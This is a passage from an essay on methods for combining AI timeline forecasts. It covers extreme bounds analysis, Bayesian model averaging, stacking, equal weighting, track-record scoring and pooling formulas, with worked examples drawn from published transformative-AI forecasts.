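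Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, thought the extreme bounds test was too strict. If a coefficient varies at all between specifications, an analyst who runs enough regressions will eventually find one in which it changes sign. He kept three controls in every regression and tested 59 other variables, each in 30,856 regressions with different combinations of the rest. Only one passed, the share of the population that is Confucian, which mostly identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

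The method also gave the same label to very different variables. Sala-i-Martin therefore replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number between 0.5 and 1. For each regression, he calculated how much of the coefficient's probability distribution lay on each side of zero. He then averaged these shares, giving more weight to regressions that fitted the data better, and reported the larger average.

| Variable | Extreme bounds | Regressions in which it was significant | Share on one side of zero, weighted | Share on one side of zero, unweighted |
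|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian share of population | 0.0038 to 0.1266 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Income in 1960 | −0.0336 to 0.0009 | 99.98% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Investment in equipment | −0.0396 to 0.5268 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Revolutions and coups | −0.0377 to 0.0358 | 2.8% | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Land area | −0.0031 to 0.0043 | 0.02% | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The last four variables are all fragile under the extreme bounds test, but initial income was significant in all but 7 of its 32,509 regressions, while land area was almost never significant. On Sala-i-Martin's measure, 21 of the 59 variables scored above 0.95.

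Sala-i-Martin's measure has its own weakness. The variable for revolutions and coups was significant in fewer than 3% of regressions, but a few of them fitted so well that they dominated the weighted average. He acknowledged that a regression can fit well for spurious reasons, for example because growth affects the supposed cause. Without the weights, four of the 21 variables drop below 0.95. Using the whole distribution keeps one odd specification from deciding the result, but the analyst then has to choose how much each specification counts.

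Both versions vary only the list of controls, but the shape of the relationship and the sample of countries matter too. When Sturm and de Haan used a method that detects and sets aside countries far from the general pattern, changes in a country's terms of trade (the prices of its exports relative to its imports) went from clearly insignificant to highly significant. *A non-linear sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions* (2000) dropped the assumption that every effect is linear and found that several distortions of the economy, including inflation, had a robust negative effect on growth. Levine and Renelt's bounds, though wide, covered only uncertainty about the controls.

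### Is the set of doubtful variables arbitrary?

Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker attacked Leamer's method in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* (1985). They pointed out that the bounds are functions of the F-statistic for dropping the doubtful variables, which economists already reported, and concluded that the method did not improve on traditional ones. They also argued that deciding which variables are doubtful is as arbitrary as the selective reporting that Leamer wanted to replace.

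Leamer's own table supports the charge of arbitrariness. The right winger and the eye-for-an-eye analyst disagree only about whether the time that murderers serve in prison must be in the equation. Yet the deterrent effect is robust for the right winger (a range from −23 to −1) and fragile for the eye-for-an-eye analyst (−29 to 2), so an analyst could get either verdict by reclassifying that one variable.

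The point about the F-statistic is weaker, because that statistic measures how much the doubtful variables help explain the outcome, and a reader cannot tell from it alone how far the coefficient of interest would move. Leamer's best defence against the charge of arbitrariness is that he published five lists and let readers find the one closest to their own. His answer in 1985, which Hlavac quotes, was that "a fragile inference is not worth taking seriously". He added that economists already tested each other's results in this way when a result mattered enough, as they had after Isaac Ehrlich claimed in 1975 that executions deter murder.

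Ehrlich was not persuaded, and he co-authored *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, which applied extreme bounds analysis to well-known models of demand, production and investment in education to expose what it called the method's inherent flaws. If the models that economists have most reason to trust fail a test, a deterrence model's failure on the same test is only weak evidence against deterrence.

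### Fragile truths and robust errors

Ericsson raised the most basic objection, that neither verdict shows whether any of the models is right. He built simple cases in which he had chosen the truth himself.

In one example, the outcome equals x minus three times z, plus noise, and x and z have a correlation of 0.5. With 100 observations, a regression that includes both variables estimates the true coefficient on x, which is 1, precisely, with a standard error of about 0.12. If the analyst treats z as doubtful and leaves it out, the coefficient on x absorbs part of z's effect and becomes 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5. The formula for the general bounds gives 0.25 ± 0.75, or −0.5 to 1. Because this range includes zero, extreme bounds analysis classifies the result as fragile, even though the correct model was in the set and the data support it overwhelmingly.

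The opposite error, a wrong estimate that looks robust, is also easy to produce. Suppose the outcome equals x plus w plus noise, but nobody thinks to include w. The only doubtful variable is z, which has no effect on the outcome and is unrelated to x and w. If x and w have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated coefficient on x will be about 1.5 whether or not z is included. With enough data, the bounds will be very narrow, but the estimate will be about 50% above the true value of 1.

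Ericsson found the same thing in a well-tested model of how much money people in Britain hold. Dropping the interest rate, which was highly significant, reversed the sign of another coefficient. He argued that a wide range is no cause for concern when one end comes from a model that statistical tests reject. In his view, a good model should explain why its rivals give different answers, a property economists call encompassing. The model with x and z does this, because it predicts that leaving out z will give −0.5.

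Supporters of bounds have a partial reply. Leamer and Herman Leonard had already proposed in 1983 to count only estimates that the data do not strongly contradict, such as those inside a 95% confidence region around the full model. This restriction removes the −0.5 in Ericsson's first case, and he agreed that it was close in spirit to encompassing. *Specification and sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions* (2002) also found some agreement between bounds and direct tests of the models, since the specifications that passed the tests included two of the few variables that extreme bounds analysis had found robust. But no restriction helps in Ericsson's second case, because every model in the set leaves out w.

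A real cause can also look fragile if it works indirectly. In Sala-i-Martin's work, revolutions and wars stopped being significant when he included the investment rate in every regression. If they slow growth by frightening investors away, controlling for investment removes the effect the economist wants to measure.

### From coefficients to timelines

A timeline is not a regression coefficient, so extreme bounds analysis applies to it only by analogy. The obvious counterpart is the lowest and highest probability that any model gives for a stated milestone by a stated date. The analogy breaks down in several places:

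- A coefficient of zero has a natural meaning, whereas a probability has no such dividing line. The person using the forecast has to supply one, such as the probability above which some precaution is worth its cost.
- There are no standard errors to add, because each model's probability already averages over its uncertain parameters.
- Timeline models are not versions of one equation with terms added or removed. There is no full model against which to test the others, and Leamer and Leonard's way of discarding poor specifications is not available.

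One advantage of the bounds on probabilities is that they hold whatever weights a reader prefers, because any weighted average of several probabilities lies between the lowest and the highest. But in a regression, restrictions that combine the doubtful variables can push the coefficient outside the range of estimates obtained by simply including or excluding them.

### Bounds on five forecasts

Epoch AI's 2023 review included five model-based forecasts of transformative AI by 2050, which ranged from 8% to 47%. The bounds don't show how much each model matters to a combined forecast. Leaving out one model at a time does. Epoch AI's staff gave biological anchors a weight of 0.50, semi-informative priors 0.28, phase transitions 0.16, and the insights-based and brain-emulation models 0.03 each. When a model drops out, the remaining weights have to be scaled up so that they still sum to 1:

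average without the model = (full average − weight × probability) ÷ (1 − weight)

The full average is 28.9%. Without biological anchors it is (28.9 − 0.50 × 47) ÷ 0.50, or about 11%.

| Model left out | Lowest and highest of the rest | Weighted average of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% to 47% | 29% |
| Biological anchors | 8% to 25% | 11% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% to 47% | 36% |
| Phase transitions | 8% to 47% | 33% |
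| Insights-based model | 8% to 47% | 29% |
| Whole brain emulation | 8% to 47% | 29% |

(Epoch AI's own average was 27%, because it fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before averaging.)

The combined forecast depends mainly on biological anchors, which supplies about four-fifths of the probability. Omitting any other model leaves the average between 29% and 36%. Anyone who wanted to improve the 2023 forecast should therefore have spent most of their time checking biological anchors and very little on the insights-based model.

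The bounds can also depend on models given very little weight. The whole brain emulation model produced the highest of the five probabilities for 2100, at 88%. Epoch AI's staff gave it 3% of the weight, partly because current AI progress has little to do with brain emulation. The same model also set the lower bound for 2030, at 1%. Leaving it out narrows the range for 2100 from 15%–88% to 15%–78%, but moves the weighted average only from 51% to 50%.

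Later forecasts have already gone outside the range of 8% to 47% given by five models published by 2023. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 as high as 65%. Such AI would very probably be transformative by 2050, so the more confident forecasters already gave a higher probability than any of the five models, and for a date 22 years earlier. The range described only those five models, so it didn't limit later forecasts.

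### When the range is worth reporting

Bounds are informative when they are narrow across very different models, or when every model falls on the same side of a decision threshold. Suppose a government in 2023 would have funded a long-term safety programme if the chance of transformative AI by 2050 was above 5%. All five models gave a higher chance than that, so the government could have acted without deciding which model was right. If the threshold had been 20%, two models would have been above it and three below. The weighted average would have been above 20% after removing any one model except biological anchors, so the decision would have depended on whether to trust that model.

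Ericsson's second case is a reason for caution even when the models agree, because they might all leave out the same thing. For example, none of the five 2023 models included a detailed simulation of AI speeding up AI research.

One poor model at either end can make the range useless. The phase-transitions model relies on economic history, so no AI system's test results since 2023 would have raised its 8%. If it stays in the set, the lower bound stays at 8% or less however much such evidence arrives. An analyst can exclude a model for a stated reason, such as a failed prediction or a different milestone, and should say how far the exclusion moves the bounds. The analyst must be willing to apply the same reason to a model at the other end, or the exclusion becomes another specification search.

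Some models are extreme without being demonstrably poor. The 12 simple time-horizon forecasts of an Automated Coder, none of which allowed the horizon to level off, ranged from August 2028 to March 2032. Measurements have ruled out a ceiling of about three hours, but not yet one of 500 hours, which is below the 2,000 hours those forecasts require. Adding a model with a 500-hour ceiling changes the range to "August 2028 to never". The new range is accurate but almost no help to someone planning for 2030, because it doesn't show whether "never" has a 2% chance or a 40% chance.

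## How should the models be weighted?

A planner who faces a range from "August 2028" to "never" needs to know how likely "never" is, and that requires a weight for each model. Statisticians have good methods for estimating these weights, but all of them need outcomes that the models tried to predict, and there are none yet for transformative AI. Forecasters therefore choose the weights by judgment, sometimes using people's track records on shorter-term questions.

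### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging treats the identity of the true model as one more unknown. Each model produces a forecast, and the combined forecast is the average of these, weighted by the probability that each model is true given the data. Leamer developed the method in his 1978 book, the same one that described specification searches. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write it as

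p(Δ | y) = Σ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) × p(Mₖ | y)

where Δ is the quantity to forecast, y is the data and Mₖ is the k-th model. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) ÷ Σ p(y | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

Here p(Mₖ) is the probability the analyst gave the model before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood, p(y | Mₖ), is the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over the parameter values the analyst thought possible beforehand.

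For example, an analyst starts with equal confidence in two models. If the data have a probability of 6% under the first and 2% under the second, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. If the first model gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and the second gives it 10%, the combined forecast is 32.5%.

Averaging over parameter values makes the weights sensitive to prior choices that hardly affect the parameter estimates. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter that the data place between −1 and 1, with a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 10. Widening the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimate, but it divides the model's probability by roughly 10 or 100 respectively, because most of the values the prior now allows fit the data badly.

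Timeline models have many such parameters. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Model has 33 and METR's own alternative has 8. Widening the priors on three vague parameters tenfold each could cut a model's odds relative to its rivals by a factor of 1,000 while barely changing its forecast.

### Averaging the growth regressions

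Economists studying growth had a clear use for the method, since extreme bounds analysis had rejected nearly everything they tested. Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth: A Bayesian Averaging of Classical Estimates Approach*, started with 67 candidate variables. Each can be in the equation or out of it, which makes 2⁶⁷, or about 150 billion billion, possible regressions. Nobody can choose sensible priors for every coefficient in all of them. They used an approximation that holds when the data contain much more information than the priors:

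weight ∝ P(M) × T^(−k/2) × SSE^(−T/2)

T is the number of observations, k is the number of variables in the regression, and SSE is its sum of squared errors. With 100 countries, the penalty for adding a variable divides the weight by 10, so the variable has to reduce SSE by about 4.5% to offset it. If it reduces SSE by 10%, the larger regression has about 19 times the weight of the smaller one. The analyst chooses only one prior parameter, the expected number of variables, and can easily check whether changing it affects the results.

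The probability that a variable belongs in the equation is the sum of the weights of all the regressions that contain it. A regression that fits badly gets almost no weight, unlike in extreme bounds analysis. Sala-i-Martin and his co-authors found that 18 of the 67 variables were robustly related to growth and three were marginally related. The evidence was strongest for the relative price of investment goods, primary-school enrolment and initial income.

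The variance of the averaged estimate is also more realistic, because it adds the spread of estimates between regressions to the uncertainty within each one. Draper accused statisticians of treating that spread as zero.

The results still depend on the pool of candidate variables, because no weighting scheme can give weight to an omitted variable. The working paper that preceded the 2004 article used 32 variables and found 11 of them robust.

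### When every candidate is wrong

Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidates is the true model, which statisticians call the M-closed case. In the M-open case, the true model is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) warns that this assumption can limit the usefulness of Bayesian averaging in the social sciences. It is at least as limiting in AI forecasting, because nobody believes that biological anchors or a three-parameter uplift model is literally true.

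In the M-open case, as data accumulate, Bayesian averaging puts all the weight on the model whose probabilities are closest to the truth, even if that model is wrong. For example, if a coin is fair but the only two models give heads a 40% chance and a 65% chance, then after 100 tosses with 50 heads the odds favour the 40% model by about 14 to 1. After 500 tosses with 250 heads, the odds are more than 600,000 to 1. The analyst is then practically certain of a model that is wrong by ten percentage points, because the odds show only that the other model is worse.

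Something similar would happen with the curves fitted to METR's time horizons. A common shortcut replaces the marginal likelihood with the leave-one-out score. The best of the four curves would then get about 400 times the weight of the worst, because their scores differ by 6 points. That is far too confident about the years after 2028, which the scores do not test. Yao and colleagues recommend at least allowing for uncertainty about future data when computing weights this way, which makes the weights more even.

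### Stacking

Yao and colleagues' preferred method is stacking, which chooses the mixture of models that would have predicted best. It starts from the same leave-one-out predictions but scores the mixture instead of each model separately. The analyst looks for the weights wₖ, none of them negative and all summing to 1, that maximise the average over all observations of

log Σ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where y₋ᵢ is the data without observation i.

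For the coin, stacking weights the 40% model at 0.6 and the 65% model at 0.4. The mixture then gives heads a probability of 50%, which is the true probability, although both models are wrong.

Stacking also handles near-duplicate models better. Equal prior weights would let time horizons dominate the 252-specification grid for an Automated Coder. Under stacking, copies of a model share the weight that one of them would have had, because adding a copy doesn't improve the mixture's score.

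A stacking weight is not the probability that a model is true. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, noted that a weighted average of models cannot reproduce a truth that arises in some other way, such as the sum of two random quantities. If one model forecasts that the capability is four years away and another that the economy will take six more years to adjust to it, the transformation is ten years away, but every weighted average of the two forecasts lies between four and six. Combining those models requires a larger model that contains both. Yao and colleagues say that building such a model is ideal in general, but it can take a lot of work.

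### Why equal weights often win

Weights estimated from past performance often don't beat a plain average, though they should. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson saw this in forecasts of output growth and named it the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis later traced much of it to errors in the estimated weights.

If two forecasters have unbiased, unrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weight on the more accurate one is 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% worse. An estimated weight will miss 0.6 by some amount, and a miss of 0.1 adds 0.025 to the variance, which cancels the gain over equal weights. Estimating the weight that precisely takes about 23 past forecasts from each person, so with a shorter record the analyst does better with equal weights.

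Correlated errors make this worse. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weight on the more accurate forecaster is 0.96. At 0.9, it is 1.35, and the other forecaster gets a negative weight. A small mistake in estimating the correlation can therefore change the weights a lot.

Equal weights work when the forecasters are about equally good. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, which is close to a tie, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 below them. So selecting good forecasters mattered a great deal, whether or not fine-tuning their weights would help.

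An equal average also depends on how many models of each kind people have published. Three of the five models in Epoch AI's 2023 review take an outside view, and they give low probabilities. Weighting all five equally puts the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at 20%, compared with 29% using the staff's weights. If someone had published a second version of the phase-transitions model that also gave 8%, the equal average would have dropped to 18% without any new evidence.

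### What the absence of transformative AI can tell us

All these methods need data for which every model gives a probability. Biological anchors gives no probability for METR's test results, and the phase-transitions model is about doublings of the world economy. The main evidence that bears on all the models is that transformative AI has not arrived.

Davidson's model does use that evidence, in the way Bayesian averaging prescribes. Under his formula, the chance of 71 straight failures from 1956 to 2026 is (1/f − 1) ÷ (1/f + 70), where f is the first-trial probability. Starting with equal weights on four values of f gives this:

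| First-trial probability f | Chance of 71 failures | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 1/100 | 58% | 25% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 35% |
| 1/1,000 | 93% | 40% |

Seven decades of failure are enough to dismiss f = 1/2. They provide little evidence for choosing among the other three values, although the chance of TAI by the start of 2036 is 5% with f = 1/100 and 0.8% with f = 1/1,000.

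The same problem affects the five models in the 2023 review, whose probabilities of TAI by 2030 ranged from 1% to 8%. If TAI has not arrived by 2030, Bayes' rule will lower the weight on biological anchors from 0.50 to 0.49. If it has arrived, the weight will rise to 0.63, but the forecast will no longer be needed.

### Weights by judgment

Cotra chose the weights on her biological anchors by judgment, and they strongly affect her forecast. Suppose there were only two anchors, one putting TAI 12 years away and the other 30 years away. The chance of TAI within 20 years would then equal the weight on the first. Cotra's anchors are wide, overlapping distributions, so the effect of the weights is weaker but still present.

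Epoch AI also published the individual weights of eight staff members, who all assessed the same five models. Each person judged how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. Epoch AI rescaled each person's answers to sum to 1, then averaged them across people. The weights on biological anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83, with an average of 0.50. Applying each person's weights to the models' probabilities for 2050 gives a combined forecast of 16% for the person with the lowest weight on biological anchors and 41% for the person with the highest. The other six forecasts fall between 25% and 38%.

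Epoch AI said its staff disagreed mainly about how much to favor inside-view models, which reason from how AI works, over outside-view ones. It asked readers not to take the weights too literally, but its averaging formula treats each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions hold. Because the weights sum to 1, the formula gives no probability to all five models being wrong.

The AI Futures Project has a similar arrangement for its three ways of locating the Automated Coder: time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to a general index of AI capability, extends the curve, and guesses how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. In August 2026 the project gave uplift the most weight, reasoning that the uplift corresponding to an Automated Coder is clearer than the corresponding revenue or time horizon,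 and that uplift should grow more nearly exponentially as effective compute increases. Time horizons are easier to measure. Revenue is a less direct sign of coding ability, since it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company devotes to customers.

Readers can check these arguments about the quality of each method, which they could not do with a bare number. The weights made little difference that month because the three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his, so some of the specification-search problem remains.

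Each author then adjusted the mixture to reflect things it left out. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier and made it slightly more confident. Brendan Halstead thought the model's probabilities of an Automated Coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%. This is roughly equivalent to moving an eighth of the weight to an unspecified model in which the milestone doesn't arrive before 2035, which represents the M-open case, though crudely.

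Allowing for unknown errors in a model need not always mean forecasting a later date. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for such errors. He had done the same with the AI 2027 timelines model, choosing 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and in August he thought his own date looked more accurate. By November, however, after METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, he expected the harder Superhuman AI Researcher milestone in 2027.

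### Scoring forecasters on nearer questions

If nobody can score the models on transformative AI itself, perhaps forecasters can be weighted by how well they predict events on the way to it. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly, since what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

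The forecasting record looks better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which examined a survey of benchmark score forecasts. The median forecasts were close on most benchmarks and 20 points too low on one. The table shows some of these results alongside Todd's.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
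| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks), 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

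Nearly all the errors are in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

But the direction of forecasters' errors depends on the type of question. In one Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Economic effects are closer to the definition of transformative AI than benchmark scores are. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This doesn't favour those who expected slow progress, because Todd expected fast progress and made the same forecast. A question can shift weight between models only if their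 forecasts for it differed.

A single outcome is also weak evidence about a probability distribution. In January Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The horizon in November was about a working week, which matches her 80th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should see an outcome at least that high one time in five. The forecast also came from extending METR's trend, so its accuracy is not evidence for or against biological anchors, even though Cotra built that model too.

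AI 2027 is unusual in that it attaches a long list of dated predictions to a single scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging to get that figure. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the 65% figure, but in July they revised it to about 75% as more data came in.

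Dividing the scenario's remaining time by the pace turns such a grade into a forecast. AI 2027 put the Automated Coder at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would arrive around December 2027, and at 84% around May 2027. The grade also depends on which predictions are included. The scenario's least accurate prediction was about public awareness of AI, and under Lifland and colleagues' August post one of the authors accepted that this probably shouldn't count towards a timeline, since public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster.

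### Does short-range accuracy earn long-range weight?

One reason to give weight to near-term accuracy is that long forecasts often contain short ones. For example, LEAP's median expert expected time horizons to grow slowly, and anyone who expects that has a reason to expect AGI later. If the short forecast turns out to be wrong, the long one loses some of its support. A reader of the August post made the modest suggestion that if one forecaster did much better on resolved near-term questions, people should start to scrutinise the others.

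One reason to give a good record less weight is that it may be due to luck. A comment under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* argued that AI researchers had probably scored decently on their 2016 forecasts by coincidence. Respondents to the 2022 survey had predicted that several milestones were about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months.

The nearer questions are also not independent tests. Suppose each of ten benchmark results was twice as likely under the fast forecaster's view as under the slow one's. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for the fast forecaster. But if all ten benchmarks rose because of one change, such as the faster trend since 2024, the right figure is closer to 2 to 1. Any period of acceleration will favour whoever was most bullish, including people who would have been just as bullish during a slowdown.

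Forecasters also learn from their errors. Todd says he had corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that LEAP's experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. Superforecasters had also changed their forecasts before that. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a 2022 tournament, they gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060 and a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. By spring 2026 their median year for AGI was 2047, assuming it arrives this century, though the definitions differ. If a current forecast already accounts for an old error, discounting it for that error counts the error twice.

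Nobody knows how quickly forecasting skill fades as questions become longer-range or less familiar. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) raises this problem for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions and may soon have the longest track records available.

It is probably fairest to apply a track record only to the part of a forecast that it tests. Suppose a sceptic expects AI to take ten years to match human experts on measurable tasks, and the economy to then take another 15 years to change. Benchmark results that cut the first estimate to three years should move the sceptic's date for transformative AI from 25 years away to 18. They don't justify changing the 15-year estimate, which depends on firms, regulators and factories. The Automated Coder forecast has much less of a second stage, so a good record on coding benchmarks and time horizons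 should count for more there than it does for transformative AI.

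## Which formula should combine the forecasts?

After weighting the models, a forecaster still has to choose how to average their forecasts. If two equally weighted models give transformative AI a 1% and a 50% chance of arriving by some date, averaging the probabilities gives 25.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, as many forecasters recommend, gives about 9%. Depending on the same choice, one well-known estimate of the risk from AI is either 1.6% or 9.7%. Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on why the models disagree.

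The choice of formula matters much less when no probability is close to 0 or 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) combines reports of 30% and 80% into 55% by averaging the probabilities and 57% by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

### Averaging probabilities, odds or dates

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The weights wᵢ sum to 1. To combine whole timelines, the forecaster takes the weighted average at every date x. If Fᵢ(x) is model i's probability that the milestone has arrived by x, the pooled probability is Σ wᵢFᵢ(x).

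The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). It multiplies them together, each raised to the power of its weight, and turns the result back into a probability:

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …  and  P = o/(1 + o)

In the example, the odds are 1/99 and 1. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of 1/99, or about 0.10, which is a probability of 9.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. So does taking the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities and that of the "no" probabilities, then rescaling the two means to sum to 1, as *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out.

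The logarithmic pool extends this to questions with many possible answers, such as the arrival date. It multiplies the models' probability densities, which measure how much probability each model puts around each date:

f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × …

Quantile averaging averages dates instead of probabilities. The forecaster takes each model's 10th percentile and averages those dates to get the pooled 10th percentile, then does the same for every other percentile:

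Q(θ) = w₁Q₁(θ) + w₂Q₂(θ) + …

Here Qᵢ(θ) is the date by which the milestone has probability θ of having arrived, according to model i. On a graph of each model's cumulative probability against date, the linear pool averages the curves vertically and quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

### What each formula preserves

The linear pool keeps probabilities consistent across a question's possible outcomes. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates this with three events, exactly one of which must happen. For example, transformative AI could arrive before 2035, between 2035 and 2050, or later or never. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. The arithmetic average gives each event a third, for a total of 100%.

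A forecaster can rescale the three figures to sum to 1, but then the probability for "before 2035" depends on whether anyone asked about the other periods. It is 32.5% if no one did and 33.3% if someone did.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes a theorem that only the linear pool, a weighted average with the same weights for every event, meets two conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes. The pooled probability of an event must depend only on the individual probabilities of that event, and the pool must agree with the individuals whenever they all agree.

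That last condition is restrictive, because a forecaster might want to trust a trend model for 2030 and an economic model for 2100. If the trend model gives 30% by 2030 and 40% by 2100, and the economic model gives 5% and 20%, switching all the weight from the first model to the second between those dates gives 30% by 2030 and 20% by 2100. This is impossible, because the probability by a later date can't be lower.

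With the logarithmic pool, forecasters get the same result whether they update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose both forecasters in the opening example learn something that is four times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by the date as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's odds by four. The geometric mean of odds gives 29% in either order. The linear pool gives 42% if they update first and 58% if they pool first. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula for which the order never matters.

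This objection to the linear pool is weaker for models than for people, because evidence should also change the models' weights. The new evidence was more probable under the model that gave 50%, so Bayesian model averaging raises that model's weight from 0.50 to 0.71. With the new weights, updating the forecasts before pooling them also gives 58%.

*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that quantile averaging preserves the shape of forecasts that differ only in location and scale. For example, if every model's forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve), the quantile average is one too, with the average mean and the average standard deviation. By contrast, the linear pool of two bell curves can have two humps.

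### Two models that barely overlap

The formulas differ most when the models disagree most. Suppose model A expects a milestone in 5 years, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and model B expects it in 25 years, with a standard deviation of 6 years. Both forecasts are normal distributions with equal weights, and their 80% intervals do not overlap.

| Forecast | 80% interval, in years from now | Chance within 8 years |
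|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.4 to 7.6 | 93% |
| Model B | 17.3 to 32.7 | 0.2% |
| Linear pool | 3.3 to 30.0 | 47% |
| Geometric mean of odds, year by year | 7.4 to 12.1 | 15% |
| Logarithmic pool of the densities | 3.6 to 10.4 | 65% |
| Quantile average | 9.9 to 20.1 | 4% |

The linear pool gives a wide interval with a hump near each end. It puts only 10% of its probability in the gap between the two models' intervals, about the same as each model does. The quantile average puts 69% there. A planner who saw only the quantile average would prepare for a date 15 years away, which is very unlikely under both models.

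The geometric mean of odds, applied year by year, also puts most of its probability in the gap, while the logarithmic pool of the densities follows the more confident model. Both are versions of the same idea, but they disagree because the first treats "within 8 years" as a single yes-or-no question and the second pools every possible date separately. The same problem arose with the three events, but here the difference is much larger than 2.6 percentage points.

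The linear pool's interval is so wide because of how its variance breaks down. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the formula:

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first term is the average of the models' own variances. The second, Draper's variance between structures, is the variance of the models' means around the pooled mean μ. In the example, the first term is (4 + 36)/2 = 20 and the second is 100, so five-sixths of the pooled variance comes from disagreement between the models.

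Quantile averaging removes that term. In the example, its standard deviation is (2 + 6)/2 = 4, a variance of 16. If model B's mean were 50 years away instead of 25, the combined mean would change but the variance would still be 16, so the combined width doesn't reflect how far apart the models' means are.

Howerton and colleagues tested the effect on simulated epidemics. Their four models disagreed about how fast a disease spreads and whether immunity wears off, which determines whether the disease dies out or persists. For total cases over a year, the linear pool scored better than the quantile average on 84% of simulated outcomes. The quantile average put one of its peaks of probability between the two patterns the models predicted, where few outcomes fell. For the height of the epidemic's first peak, immunity hardly mattered and the models differed mainly in one parameter, the rate of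 spread. The quantile average did better on 54% of outcomes for this measure, and on 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates.

Howerton and colleagues simulated outcomes from the same kinds of models they were pooling, so one of the candidate structures was always right. Forecasters of transformative AI can't assume that any of their candidate structures is right, but the result still supports using the linear pool for structural disagreement and quantile averaging for noise in a parameter.

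### When a wide pool is too wide

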